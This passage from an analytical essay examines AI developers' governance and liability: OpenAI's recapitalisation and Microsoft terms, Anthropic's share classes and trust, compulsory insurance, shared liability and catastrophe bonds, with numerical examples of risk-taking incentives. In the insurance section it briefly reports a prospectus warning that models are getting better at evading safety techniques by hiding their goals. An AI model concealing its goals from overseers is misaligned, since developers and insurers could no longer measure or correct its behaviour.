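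This last effect contradicts the common view that removing the cap simply made OpenAI more reckless, but it depends on the Foundation paying attention to money. A board that cared only about its mission would have rejected the fast plan under either structure. Such a board may even find the plan harder to reject now that the Foundation has $130bn of its own at stake and has promised to spend $25bn on health research and making society more resilient to AI.

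The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to obtain more shares later on terms fixed in advance. It pays out if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, or about 16.6% a year. The further the price is above that level, the more shares the Foundation gets. Based on the October 2025 valuation, a tenfold rise would make OpenAI worth about $5 trillion, or more if it issues new shares in the meantime.

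The warrant is a call option, so it could increase the Foundation's appetite for risk near the threshold. Suppose the warrant paid 10% of any value above $5 trillion, and OpenAI was worth exactly that much shortly before the warrant expired. A plan that would add 5% if it succeeded would raise the Foundation's total from $1.3 trillion to $1.39 trillion. The Foundation would gain on average if the chance of disaster was below about 6.5%, compared with 4.8% for other shareholders. Far below the threshold, the warrant would make little difference to a gamble of this size.

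The 10% is an assumption. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* points out that OpenAI has not published how many shares the Foundation could get from the warrant. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the lost residual claim the Foundation got back. The article also reports Mowshowitz's argument that a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the shares.

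### Delaware's conditions on safety decisions

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, agreed not to object to OpenAI's recapitalisation, and California's, Rob Bonta, told Fortune that he would not oppose it in court. Both had negotiated concessions first. Under one of Delaware's terms, quoted in Transformer, OpenAI Group's directors "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders" on safety and security issues.

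This rule goes further than the ordinary law for public benefit corporations, under which directors balance stockholders' interests against other interests. The rule does not change the payoff in the example, but directors who obeyed it would ignore the $395m and count only the $5bn of harm.

The rule applies only to safety and security, and many decisions about AI are also commercial. A board that moves a launch up by two months may treat this as a competitive decision, even though it leaves less time for testing. It is also hard to prove what directors were considering when they voted.

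The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order OpenAI to reduce a risk and can halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own risk thresholds. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board, although he may attend meetings of the Group's board without a vote. The Foundation's other directors joined both boards, and OpenAI promised to move one more of them to the Foundation's board alone within a year. The Foundation can replace the Group's directors, but because the boards overlap so much, its directors would largely be replacing themselves.

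### Investors who profit in other ways

Microsoft's dealings with OpenAI illustrate Weiss's objection that a cap on share returns does not constrain investors who profit in other ways. Such investors are common, since only 11% of the corporate venture units in the survey he cites put financial goals first.

Weiss thinks a kind of deal that appeared in 2024 shows what these investors want. Amazon hired staff from the AI start-up Adept, Google from Character.AI and Microsoft from Inflection. Each licensed the start-up's technology instead of buying the company, and the licence fees repaid the start-up's investors. A corporate investor that mainly wants the technology and the engineers can get both this way, and a cap on the returns from its shares would not affect that.

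Individuals can also profit in other ways. OpenAI reportedly made or discussed deals with companies in which Altman had invested, including the fusion start-up Helion and the forum site Reddit. Altman reportedly took no shares in OpenAI Group, so a cap on its shares could not have influenced him directly.

The October 2025 agreement gave Microsoft access to OpenAI's models until 2032, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250bn of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft also kept its share of about 20% of OpenAI's revenue. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10bn of revenue in the quarter to September 30, 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total. Much of that pays for data centres and electricity, but even a 10% margin would be worth $1bn a quarter.

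A share of revenue pays its holder more as revenue grows, even if the growth is unprofitable. Suppose OpenAI spends a dollar to earn an extra dollar of revenue. It then owes Microsoft 20 cents, so OpenAI's value falls by 20 cents. Microsoft owns 27% of OpenAI, so it loses 5.4 cents on its shares and gains 14.6 cents overall.

Whether such income makes an investor more willing to risk a disaster depends on when the money arrives. A small sales profit that comes only after a success can cancel a cap's effect, as the earlier analysis showed. But an investor who already earns money from the company would lose that money in a disaster. Suppose an investor with a $5bn cap has existing contracts worth $1bn, and success would raise the contracts' value by 5%. The investor would then accept at most about a 0.8% chance of disaster, compared with 0% for an investor with only the capped shares and 4.8%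 for an uncapped owner. Weiss is right that other profits weaken a cap, but they do not always cancel its effect.

### Later changes to Microsoft's terms, and the delayed listing

Under an unusual term in its original deal, Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's new technology if OpenAI declared that it had built AGI. This gave Microsoft a reason to want OpenAI to delay the declaration, though not necessarily the technology itself.

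OpenAI and Microsoft removed this limit in two steps. In October 2025 they extended Microsoft's access to cover AGI and agreed that an independent panel would have to verify any declaration that OpenAI had achieved it. A verified declaration would still end the revenue share. In April 2026 they made the revenue payments independent of OpenAI's technical progress. Quartz (2026) reports that the 20% rate will continue until 2030 but that total payments are now capped. Microsoft also gave up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models and stopped sharing its own revenue with OpenAI. Microsoft is still OpenAI's main cloud provider, and OpenAI (2026) promised that its products would ship first on Microsoft's cloud.

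Once OpenAI's payments to Microsoft reach the new cap, Microsoft will no longer be paid directly from OpenAI's additional revenue. It will still gain through its shares and its cloud sales, which are uncapped.

The recapitalisation also cleared the way for OpenAI to sell shares to the public. On June 8, 2026 the company announced that it had confidentially filed a draft prospectus but had not settled on a date (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* put the company's value at $852bn. In September Altman ruled out a listing in 2026 and said that OpenAI had to work out what safety and alignment would require (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). The likely date is now 2027, according to Garfinkle (2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been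 pushed to 2027*).

The delay is weak evidence that OpenAI puts safety before money, because a company that can raise large sums privately loses little by waiting. Altman's explanation may still be sincere.

### Control under pressure

OpenAI's nonprofit board used its power to dismiss Altman in November 2023. Many employees threatened to leave and join Microsoft, and the board took him back within days. Most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him then left. Neither Microsoft nor the employees could vote on the decision, but the company could not have continued as it was without them.

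*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a Harvard Law Review chapter, uses this episode to argue that OpenAI and Anthropic protected themselves against the wrong people. Its title comes from a theory by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales about companies with many small shareholders. Suppose a bidder offers a high price for such a company and plans to raise its profits by polluting. Each shareholder may dislike pollution but accepts the money, knowing that one vote will hardly affect the outcome. Directors who want to keep control may start polluting before any bidder appears.

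The usual remedy is to take power away from shareholders, as both AI companies did. The Harvard chapter argues that this leaves out "superstakeholders", the employees with rare skills and suppliers of computing power who can stop the company from working and have also received a share of its future profits. OpenAI's cap could have weakened their interest in profit, but only for those whose returns were close to the cap. The 2023 revolt does not prove that employees were motivated by money, because many may have trusted Altman more than they trusted the board.

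In Weiss's example of directors under this kind of pressure, an investor threatens to cut off funding and close a start-up unless it releases a product without a safety feature. The directors want whatever is best for society, and closing the company is worth zero.

| Social value of release without / with the feature | What directors do if free to choose | What they do under the threat | Loss to society from the threat |
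|---|---|---|---|
| −15 / −5 | Do not release | Do not release | 0 |
| −5 / 5 | Release with the feature | Let the company close | 5 |
| 5 / 15 | Release without delay once the feature is ready | Release without the feature | 10 |

The threat does most harm when the product is worth having even without the feature, because the directors then have good reason to compromise. For a catastrophic tail risk, much depends on whether the directors recognise that they are in one of the first two rows, because a product with a 1% chance of doing $500bn of harm will look like one from the third row to anyone who overlooks that chance.

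Weiss also doubts that outside directors will always notice such dangers. The people who built a system usually understand it better than a director who sees it a few times a year, particularly when the danger is technical. Even a board of independent experts with no financial reason to accept a risk may therefore fail to see it.

### Anthropic's shares and votes

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. They separated control of the company from the right to its profits, but did not cap investors' returns. The 2026 public offering separated control and profits further. Anthropic's prospectus describes five classes of common stock.

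| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | One per share | Ordinary, with no cap |
| N | Strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Same as Class A |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | None |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of the other directors | None |
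| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. It shares the company's purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic chose the first five trustees, who serve one-year terms and elect their successors. The original plan let the trust elect more directors in stages, reaching a majority of the board by May 2027 or eight months after Anthropic had raised $6bn, whichever came first. The Harvard chapter estimates that Anthropic passed $6bn in the first half of 2024.

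A trustee gets nothing from the company under either the careful plan or the fast one, so the theory of payoffs does little to predict which a trustee will choose. OpenAI's nonprofit, by contrast, had both control and the residual claim. Anthropic's arrangement removes the financial temptation from the people who choose most of the directors, but they also lose no money if the company fails.

Public investors get uncapped returns but almost no control. If they owned shares in the example company and knew the odds, they would favour the fast plan, but they could not outvote the founders on any general matter. They influence the company mainly through the price they will pay for new shares. Anthropic's strategic partners hold non-voting shares, but Weiss's point about informal power applies to any partner that supplies something the company needs. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to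 buy computing power at roughly $800bn.

Limiting shareholders' control does not protect Anthropic from competition. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the company's central business plan is to have AI speed up its own development, and it expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. He also reads the company as unwilling to slow down unilaterally at the frontier. Fear of being overtaken can make owners accept much more danger. A founder or trustee who does not care about profit could accept it too, if they believe the world is safer with Anthropic in the lead.

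### The founders' pledge

In October 2026 Fortune reported that Anthropic's seven co-founders had each pledged to give away 80% of their equity. They can do this without losing control because their votes come from the single Class F share, not the shares they would give away.

The founder from the earlier example owns a fifth of the company and has $20m elsewhere. The table shows how making the same pledge would affect her if she counted only the money she keeps.

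| | Keeps everything | Gives away 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Value of her stake under the careful plan | $2bn | $0.4bn |
| Average gain from the fast plan | $79m | $15.8m |
| Highest chance of disaster accepted if she cares only about average wealth | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Highest chance accepted if she is risk-averse | 1.0% | 1.5% |

The pledge takes the same fraction of every outcome, so it doesn't change the shape of the founder's payoff. A founder who cares only about average wealth will accept the same risk as before, while a risk-averse founder will accept slightly more, because her other savings now make up a larger part of what she would have left after a disaster. A pledge would flatten the payoff only if it took a larger fraction of very high profits, as the proposed Windfall Clause does.

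The pledge does reduce the founder's average cost of turning down the fast plan, from $79m to $15.8m. If she is willing to give up to $20m to spare strangers $5bn of average harm, the pledge changes her decision. Weiss attributes the same reasoning to return caps, and it works only if she already cares about the people at risk.

How she thinks about the donated money could instead raise her limit. Most people get much less from their second billion dollars than from their first, which makes them careful, but a charity that buys medicines may do almost as much good with the second as with the first. A founder who thinks of her shares mainly as future donations may care only about the average sum, so her limit could rise from about 1% towards 4.8%. If she plans to spend the money on preventing AI disasters, she would presumably also count the harm her own company might do.

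### How others can overrule the trust

When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it also described a "failsafe" that allowed sufficiently large supermajorities of shareholders to change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. This protects the company against foolish trustees, but it also means that the trust can restrain shareholders only while enough of them accept it.

Mowshowitz concludes from the 2026 prospectus that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely through their Class F share, and that founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The employees' share of that power presumably comes from their Class E shares, which vote only on limited matters. Both groups have money at stake in Anthropic's success, although the founders have promised to give most of theirs away. If the trust tried to stop a profitable but dangerous plan, it could therefore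 need the consent of people who would gain from the plan. At OpenAI in 2023, employees reversed a board decision without a formal vote.

The opposite failure, in which the trustees allow too much, has even fewer remedies. According to Anthropic's legal advisers, the trustees can be sued by the company or by long-standing stockholders who together hold enough stock. The Harvard chapter points out that stockholders might sue a trustee who damages the company but would be unlikely to sue one who permits an unsafe plan that makes them money. People outside the company have no right to sue under this arrangement.

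The trust would gain power if the founders left. Fortune reported that the founders' special vote ends once their holding company has had fewer than three of them as members for 90 days. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic after that, but he thinks its members are better suited to corporate governance than to AI safety.

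## Liability insurance as a corrective

A company with liability insurance pays a premium each year, and the insurer pays the people the company injures, up to the policy's limit. An insurer that expects to pay for a disaster will want to charge more to companies that are more likely to cause one. Owners then pay something towards a disaster every year, even if the disaster itself would bankrupt them long before they had paid for it and their managers expect to leave before anything goes wrong.

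Few companies would choose to buy enough of this insurance, because the owners of a judgment-proof company would be paying to protect strangers from a loss that no court could make the owners bear. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* therefore argues that the law has to require it.

### What a fair premium does

Suppose the law requires the example company to insure against harm to outsiders, and the insurer can see which plan the company has chosen. A fair premium equals the average claim. The careful plan never causes a disaster, so its premium is zero. The fast plan has a 1% chance of disaster, so its premium is 1% of the amount insured. The owners pay the premium in advance, and a disaster would still destroy the company.

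| Cover | Premium for the fast plan | Owners' average gain from the fast plan | Highest chance of disaster they accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $395m | 4.8% |
| $1bn | $10m | $385m | 4.3% |
| $10bn | $100m | $295m | 2.4% |
| $39.5bn | $395m | $0 | 1.0% |
| $200bn | $2bn | −$1.6bn | 0.2% |
| $500bn | $5bn | −$4.6bn | 0.1% |

A $1bn policy costs $10m and does not change the owners' choice. They abandon the fast plan only if the cover exceeds about $39.5bn, when the premium exceeds their $395m gain. That is almost the same as the $40bn bill that would deter owners who had to pay after a disaster, because a fair premium is that bill multiplied by its probability and collected in advance. Collecting in advance is an advantage because regulators under double liability obtained only a little over half of what they demanded from shareholders.

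Smaller policies can still help if the company can buy safety in small steps. In the earlier example, where each halving of the risk cost $35m, uninsured owners paid for only one halving, which left a 0.5% risk. If the premium fell in proportion to the risk, $4bn of cover would make a second halving worth buying, and $18bn would justify a third, bringing the risk down to 0.125%.

The return structure determines who bears the premium. If investors' returns are capped at $5bn, the premium comes out of the charity's share, and it would outweigh the charity's $445m average gain only if the cover exceeded $44.5bn. A manager paid a percentage of the company's value above $9bn would prefer the fast plan until the cover reached about $49bn.

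### When the insurer cannot tell the plans apart

A premium that is the same for both plans does not affect the choice between them. Suppose the insurer assumes every company is following the fast plan and charges $395m for $39.5bn of cover, so a careful company pays for a danger it did not create. The careful plan is then worth $9.605bn to the owners and the fast plan $10bn, so the gap is still $395m.

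*Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets* (Boomhower, 2015) describes the two extremes. If insurers can observe a company's safety effort perfectly, compulsory insurance produces the right amount of care and the right mix of companies. If they can't observe it at all, companies take no more care than before, and the premium discourages them from entering the business, as a tax would.

That tax can still be useful. With a 3% chance of disaster, the fast plan was worth $10.2bn to the owners but minus $4.8bn to society. A fair premium for $500bn of cover would be $15bn, so nobody would start the company if this were the only plan available.

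Badly priced insurance can also make owners less careful, a problem called moral hazard. Suppose the insurer pays all the victims and the company survives the disaster with its $10bn value intact. If the premium is the same for both plans, the fast plan leaves the owners with $10.5bn if there is no disaster and $10bn if there is one, compared with $10bn from the careful plan. The fast plan can't leave them worse off, so they would accept any chance of disaster.

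Insurers try to prevent this by leaving part of each loss with the customer, inspecting the customer's operations and making cover conditional on safe practices. Imperfect inspection weakens the deterrent but does not remove it. If the insurer detected the fast plan only half the time, and otherwise charged nothing for it, deterring the owners would require $79bn of cover instead of $39.5bn.

An insurer of AI developers might do worse than that. Nolan reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its models are getting better at evading some safety techniques, for example by hiding their goals. This may make it harder for the company to measure how well its models' behaviour matches its intentions. An outside insurer would start with less information than Anthropic has.

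### Oil wells in Texas

Texas had almost 5,000 oil and gas producers in 2012, and the vast majority had annual revenue below $2m. A well left unplugged can contaminate groundwater, and a small producer could avoid the cost of plugging it by going bankrupt.

The state began requiring bonds from some producers in 1991 and from all producers in 2001. A producer could deposit assets with the regulator or buy a surety bond, under which an insurer promises to pay the state, up to a limit, if the producer goes out of business and leaves environmental costs behind. Insurers charged higher premiums to financially weak producers and those with poor safety records.

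Each firm had to comply by the time it renewed its annual licence, and the renewal date depended on when it had first applied. The timing was therefore close to random, which makes this better evidence than a comparison of states or industries. Boomhower found that the 2001 rule immediately pushed about 6% of producers out of the market, raising the exit rate almost 70% above normal. Those that left were mostly small and more likely to have poor environmental records.

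Among the firms that stayed, the smallest 80% cut their oil production by about 4% on average, while the largest 20% did not change theirs. Far fewer firms abandoned unplugged wells, and well blowouts and violations of water-protection rules also fell substantially.

The published version of the study, *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower 2019), adds that most of the affected production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) shows that water violations fell noticeably among small drillers but not among large ones. Shavell's theory predicts this difference, because the large drillers already had enough assets to pay for most of the damage they might cause.

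Large AI developers may need such a rule too. Even a developer worth $1 trillion could be as judgment-proof as a small Texan driller if it could cause a large enough disaster. But much of the Texas result came from the worst firms leaving, which would help less if the main danger came from the industry leaders.

Even in oil and gas, companies have found a way to avoid their cleanup costs. In *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman found that American wells with low revenue are transferred especially often and tend to go to firms with lower revenue. The transferred wells later produce about as much as similar wells, but their new owners are less likely to plug them. Transferring wells to avoid cleanup remains profitable when the required bond is small compared with the cleanup cost, and Boomhower notes that many states and the federal government require only small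 bonds.

### Fuel tanks in Michigan

Michigan provides a cleaner test of whether the price of insurance matters, because its petrol stations had cover before and after the change. From the late 1980s, federal rules required owners of underground fuel tanks to show that they could pay for leaks, usually with cover of at least $1m per leak. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up state funds that let owners meet this requirement for a low fee, which was the same for new and rusting tanks.

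By the mid-1990s, the funds in Michigan and Illinois were insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax to rescue its fund. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and tank owners had to buy private insurance from July 1995. The Cato Institute's *Does Private Insurance Reduce Environmental Accidents?* gives one insurer's prices, which ranged from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank over 35 years old. Over 30 years, a double-walled tank saved its owner more than $5,300 in premiums at present value but cost only about $3,000 more to buy.

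| | Leaks per 100 facilities a year, before 1995 | After 1995 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |

Leaks were falling everywhere as owners replaced old tanks to meet federal standards, so the effect of Michigan's switch to private insurance is the extra fall there. Yin, Kunreuther and White estimate in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* that the switch reduced leaks by more than 20%, avoiding over 3,000 leaks in eight years and saving more than $400m.

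Privately insured owners might have hidden more of their leaks, but this probably explains little of the difference, because owners faced fines of $11,000 a day for failing to report a leak and buyers normally test the soil before they purchase a station. I'd worry more that Michigan started with slightly older tanks and more leaks than Illinois, so it may have had more room to improve.

*Can environmental insurance succeed where other strategies fail?* (Haitao Yin, Alexander Pfaff and Howard Kunreuther, 2011) compares insurance with other policies for fuel tanks. Fines imposed after a leak give small firms too little reason to take care, because they can avoid paying by declaring bankruptcy. Safety rules fail when regulators lack the staff to check every station. Insurance can work where both fail, because the owner pays the insurer before any leak occurs and the insurer has its own reason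 to check the tank.

Fuel tanks are nearly ideal for insurers. They leak often enough for an insurer to learn which kinds are dangerous, and their age and construction are easy to verify. The average cleanup cost $125,000, an eighth of the minimum cover. The example company would need a $4 trillion policy to have the same ratio of cover to harm.

### Nuclear power's shared bill

An accident at a nuclear power station could cost far more than its operator owns. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 deals with this by combining compulsory insurance, a promise of money from the whole industry and a limit on liability. These are the sums since 2024:

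| Part of the bill | Who pays |
|---|---|
| First $500m | Private insurers, under a policy for the site |
| Roughly the next $16bn | The operators of all the country's large reactors, at up to about $166m per reactor |
| Anything beyond that | Nobody automatically, though Congress has undertaken to consider what else to do |

The operators pay their share only after an accident, and no more than about $25m per reactor in any year. The whole arrangement would cover about 3% of the harm in the example. Japan's government estimated in 2016 that the Fukushima disaster would cost about $190bn, more than eleven times the total American coverage.

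The shared charge gives an operator only a slightly stronger reason to run its own reactor safely. A 1% chance of owing $166m costs $1.7m on average, which is little compared with the value of a working reactor. But the charge also gives the operator a reason to care about safety at the roughly 95 reactors in the scheme, because an accident at any of them could trigger the same charge.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) argues that this arrangement helped make nuclear insurers and operators effective private regulators. The insurers pool their money through American Nuclear Insurers, which sends specialised engineers to inspect plants. Operators also own a mutual insurer, whose members must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspects plants and shares what it learns. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute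 took them to the utility's board and the government regulator, and two of the utility's top executives lost their jobs.

This example is encouraging, but it does not isolate the effect of insurance. American reactors also have a powerful government regulator, and the industry formed the institute in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island caused public fear that threatened every operator's business, whatever its insurance. The United States has had too few serious nuclear accidents to show how much each influence contributed.

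### A mutual insurer for AI developers

Cristian Trout also wrote *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, which applies these lessons to AI. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance business that could gain from wider use of insurance, but he says it did not fund his research.

Trout argues that insurance can reduce harm only if companies would otherwise take too little care and insurers are able and motivated to correct them. He finds many reasons to expect AI developers to be careless, including limited assets, competition for customers and overconfident founders. The condition on insurers is harder to meet, because courts must assign liability clearly and enough money must be at stake to justify studying each customer closely.

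Competition can discourage insurers from paying to make their customers safer, because a rival that didn't pay for the improvement can then offer a lower premium. A single insurer avoids this problem, but under a negligence rule it may have an incentive to let industry practice stay lax. Courts often judge a company's care against normal practice in its industry, so lax practice can keep claims down. Trout therefore prefers strict liability, which removes this incentive.

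He compares two ways of writing an insurance requirement.

| | The version he expects to achieve little | The version he recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and businesses that use AI | The few developers at the frontier |
| Harms covered | A wide range, with catastrophes easy to exclude | Named catastrophic risks, with no such exclusions |
| Minimum cover | About $100m | $2bn or more |
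| Permitted insurers | Almost any, including a developer's own subsidiary | Financially strong insurers that no single developer owns |

The ban on using a subsidiary matters because companies such as Google and Microsoft already own insurers that cover only their parent. A payment from such an insurer would move money within the group, and no outsider would have examined the risk.

Insurers told Trout they might provide a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover for a yearly premium of 6% to 10% of the limit, compared with 0.05% to 0.5% for typical cyber insurance. He expects ordinary insurers to refuse to cover more than about $500m. He wants governments to encourage AI developers to form a mutual insurer, and to threaten them with a more expensive alternative, a pool that insurers would be forced to join.

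In the example, Trout's $2bn minimum is far too small for the premium to deter the owners from the fast plan. A fair premium would be $20m, and even one set at 10% of the limit would be $200m, about half of what the owners gain from that plan. The insurer also has no financial reason to prevent losses above the policy limit. Halving the risk would save it $10m on average, compared with $2.5bn for the people outside.

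The $2bn minimum also looks small beside the wealth of today's leading developers. Anthropic held $131bn in cash before its public offering, enough to pay a claim of that size 65 times. Trout suggested in 2024 that a limit on liability much above $200bn would probably reduce AI activity without making developers more careful. He may be right, but $200bn is 100 times the minimum he proposed a year later.

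His proposal would therefore have to work mainly through the insurer's power to refuse cover. If a developer could not legally operate without insurance, losing it would cost far more than any premium. If the insurer cancelled the policy whenever it detected the fast plan, and the company then had to close, even a 4% chance of detection would make the owners choose the careful plan.

Developers that own the insurer might be reluctant to use that power. They understand the technology better than an outside insurer would, and Trout imagines them lending engineers to the mutual, as nuclear operators lend staff to their institute. But they would also be judging practices they follow themselves. If five developers shared every loss equally and paid equal premiums, a member that chose the fast plan would bear only $4m of the $20m average claim. Participants in Füllbrunn and Neugebauer's experiment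 spent much less on prevention when their group shared the losses.

A new mutual would also start with little money. If each of five members had a 1% chance of disaster each year, fair premiums for $2bn of cover per member would bring in $100m a year in total. Collecting enough for one full payout would take 20 years, with a 63% chance of at least one disaster in that time. The members would have to put in capital at the start or find someone else to carry much of the risk.

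Trout acknowledges other limits. Insurance does not cover harm the customer causes deliberately, and it does little about harm so widely spread that nobody can trace it to one company. Relying on private insurers might also leave governments with too little expertise of their own. But insurers sometimes lobby for stricter public rules, as American car insurers did for airbags.

### What cyber insurance suggests

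In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), the legal scholar Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff argued that insurance would do less for AI safety than its supporters hope. They drew on the record of cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and computer failures. They expect insurers to have great difficulty pricing the risk of an individual AI developer, and to base premiums mostly on things that are easy to check, such as the company's size and the industries that use its products.

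Two developers of the same size, selling to the same customers, would pay the same premium even if one followed the careful plan and the other the fast one. Trout replies that crude prices can still discourage companies from deploying AI too quickly or too widely. He adds that insurers can require particular precautions even if they can't price them. Many cyber insurers, for example, only cover companies whose staff need more than a password to log in.

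This reply is convincing for precautions that everyone knows are useful, but less so for a danger that nobody yet knows how to prevent, because an insurer can't require a precaution that doesn't exist. A checklist might even give a developer false confidence.

Trout also points out that cyber insurers have priced their business well overall. In 2017, the year of the global WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of premiums in claims, even though NotPetya alone caused about $3bn in insured losses. Their losses rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, which Trout attributes to the pandemic, and later returned to normal.

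The 2017 figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Much of the NotPetya loss fell on ordinary property insurance, including the drug company Merck's $1.4bn claim, so it did not test the pricing of cyber policies. Insurers also stayed profitable partly by excluding catastrophes from coverage. Trout accepts that good overall results are weak evidence that insurers can rank their customers by risk, which they would need to do to deter the fast plan.

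Covid-19 showed that insurers can be hurt by risks they have overlooked. Life insurers had long included pandemics in their models and coped fairly well, but property and cyber insurers had not recognised how exposed they were and suffered heavy losses. An insurer covering AI could begin with the many possible catastrophes that developers and researchers have described, but it would have no record of past claims to show what it had missed.

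### Penalties for near misses

Another approach is to make companies pay more for accidents they can afford. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts award punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss, when an AI system causes a small accident that could easily have become a catastrophe. That way, the company would still have money to pay for the risk it took.

Suppose the fast plan also has a 10% chance of a near miss, which does little harm and leaves the company intact. A penalty of just under $4bn for each near miss would cost the owners $395m on average, enough to remove their incentive to choose the plan. The company could pay the penalty from its $10.5bn. If near misses were only as common as disasters, the penalty would have to be $39.5bn, and the company would be judgment-proof again. The proposal can deter the fast plan only if near misses are at least about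 four times as common as disasters.

Courts would also need to be willing to impose such penalties. The US Supreme Court held in 2003 that punitive damages of more than nine times the victim's compensation would rarely be constitutional. Under that limit, a near miss that did $10m of harm could lead to a penalty of about $90m, far below the necessary $4bn. Weil recognised that the law would have to change. Large penalties would also give companies a strong reason to hide near misses, the events that insurers and regulators most need to learn about.

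### Making rivals share the bill

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes that if a disaster costs more than the responsible developer can pay, the other frontier developers should pay the rest. Each would owe a share based on a rough measure of its riskiness, such as the computing power it uses and its revenue from AI. Friedman modelled this on the American associations through which insurers cover the debts of a failed competitor.

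Suppose the example company has four rivals, each worth $100bn. After the $500bn disaster, they would together pay up to $400bn. The fast plan would therefore cost each rival $1bn on average, or $4bn in total, about ten times what the company's owners gain. The rivals could afford to pay the company to give up the plan, and would have good reason to share safety techniques with it.

The rule would not directly change the incentives of the company's own owners. They would still gain $395m from the fast plan, because they can lose no more than their company, however much the rivals pay. The rule works only if the rivals can find out about the plan and stop it. Competitors guard information about their models closely. Agreements between them can also break competition law, so Friedman suggests an explicit exemption.

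Friedman's main safeguard against moral hazard is to make the responsible company exhaust its own money before its rivals pay anything. He worries, though, that this might bankrupt a developer close to an important safety discovery, or let a less scrupulous buyer acquire its technology. Other options include setting a fixed amount that the company must pay before its rivals contribute, and making the rivals' payments a loan that the company has to repay. If the fixed amount were too small to bankrupt the company, its owners would have less reason to be careful, because they might keep part of the company after a disaster.

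He argues that any remaining moral hazard would at least fall on other AI developers instead of the public, giving them more reason to watch one another. The argument is persuasive if there are a few large developers under the same legal system. Such monitoring would be less effective against a company in another country or a small start-up the others had never noticed.

### Selling the risk to investors

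Investors in a catastrophe bond put up the money for a disaster in advance. They deposit cash in return for interest and lose some or all of that cash if a specified event occurs. Unlike an insurer, the bond can't run out of money when a claim is made, because the full sum is already in an account. Alphabet, Google's parent company, used catastrophe bonds for earthquake cover in 2020.

For AI, the prices of such bonds could also show outsiders which developers investors think are more dangerous, because investors would demand more interest from those developers. This would work only for disasters that leave investors alive and able to collect. The bonds also need a precise definition of the event that triggers payment, which is harder to write for an AI accident than for an earthquake of a given magnitude.

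The supply of money is limited too. The catastrophe bond market was about $50bn at the end of 2024, so the $39.5bn needed to deter the fast plan would have used up most of it. Investors like these bonds partly because hurricanes and earthquakes rarely move the stock market. A major AI disaster probably would, so they would want much higher interest.

### The market in 2026

Commercial insurers have been moving away from AI risks. In late 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators to let them offer policies that exclude AI-related claims. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard wording for many American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. These exclusions mostly concern businesses that use AI, but they indicate that insurers have little appetite for covering AI developers,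 whose risks are less familiar.

Anthropic told investors in a filing that its present insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). According to Nolan, the company warned that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might have the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident.

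Anthropic has trouble fully insuring even ordinary claims. Insurance did not cover all of its $1.5bn copyright settlement (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). Some of the indemnities it has given (promises to cover another party's losses) also have no upper limit.

The warning about total capacity is plausible. The world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, held about $700bn of capital at the end of 2024, and that money also had to support cover for hurricanes, earthquakes and much else. A single $500bn claim would consume most of it. Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, which no private insurer could have paid. For losses on that scale, Trout expects the government to act as insurer of last resort. It could charge developers a premium for this, but providing the cover free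 would bring back the moral hazard.

Lawmakers could also shrink the role of insurance by reducing the liability it covers. The RISE Act, a bill that Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect AI developers from some lawsuits over errors by professionals who use their products, if the developers publish certain technical information. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but not to carry insurance.

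## Windfall commitments as a corrective

A windfall commitment shrinks a company's reward for success, whereas compulsory insurance charges it for the chance that it causes a disaster. Companies may find the commitment easier to accept than a large yearly premium because it costs them almost nothing unless they become enormously rich.

### The Windfall Clause

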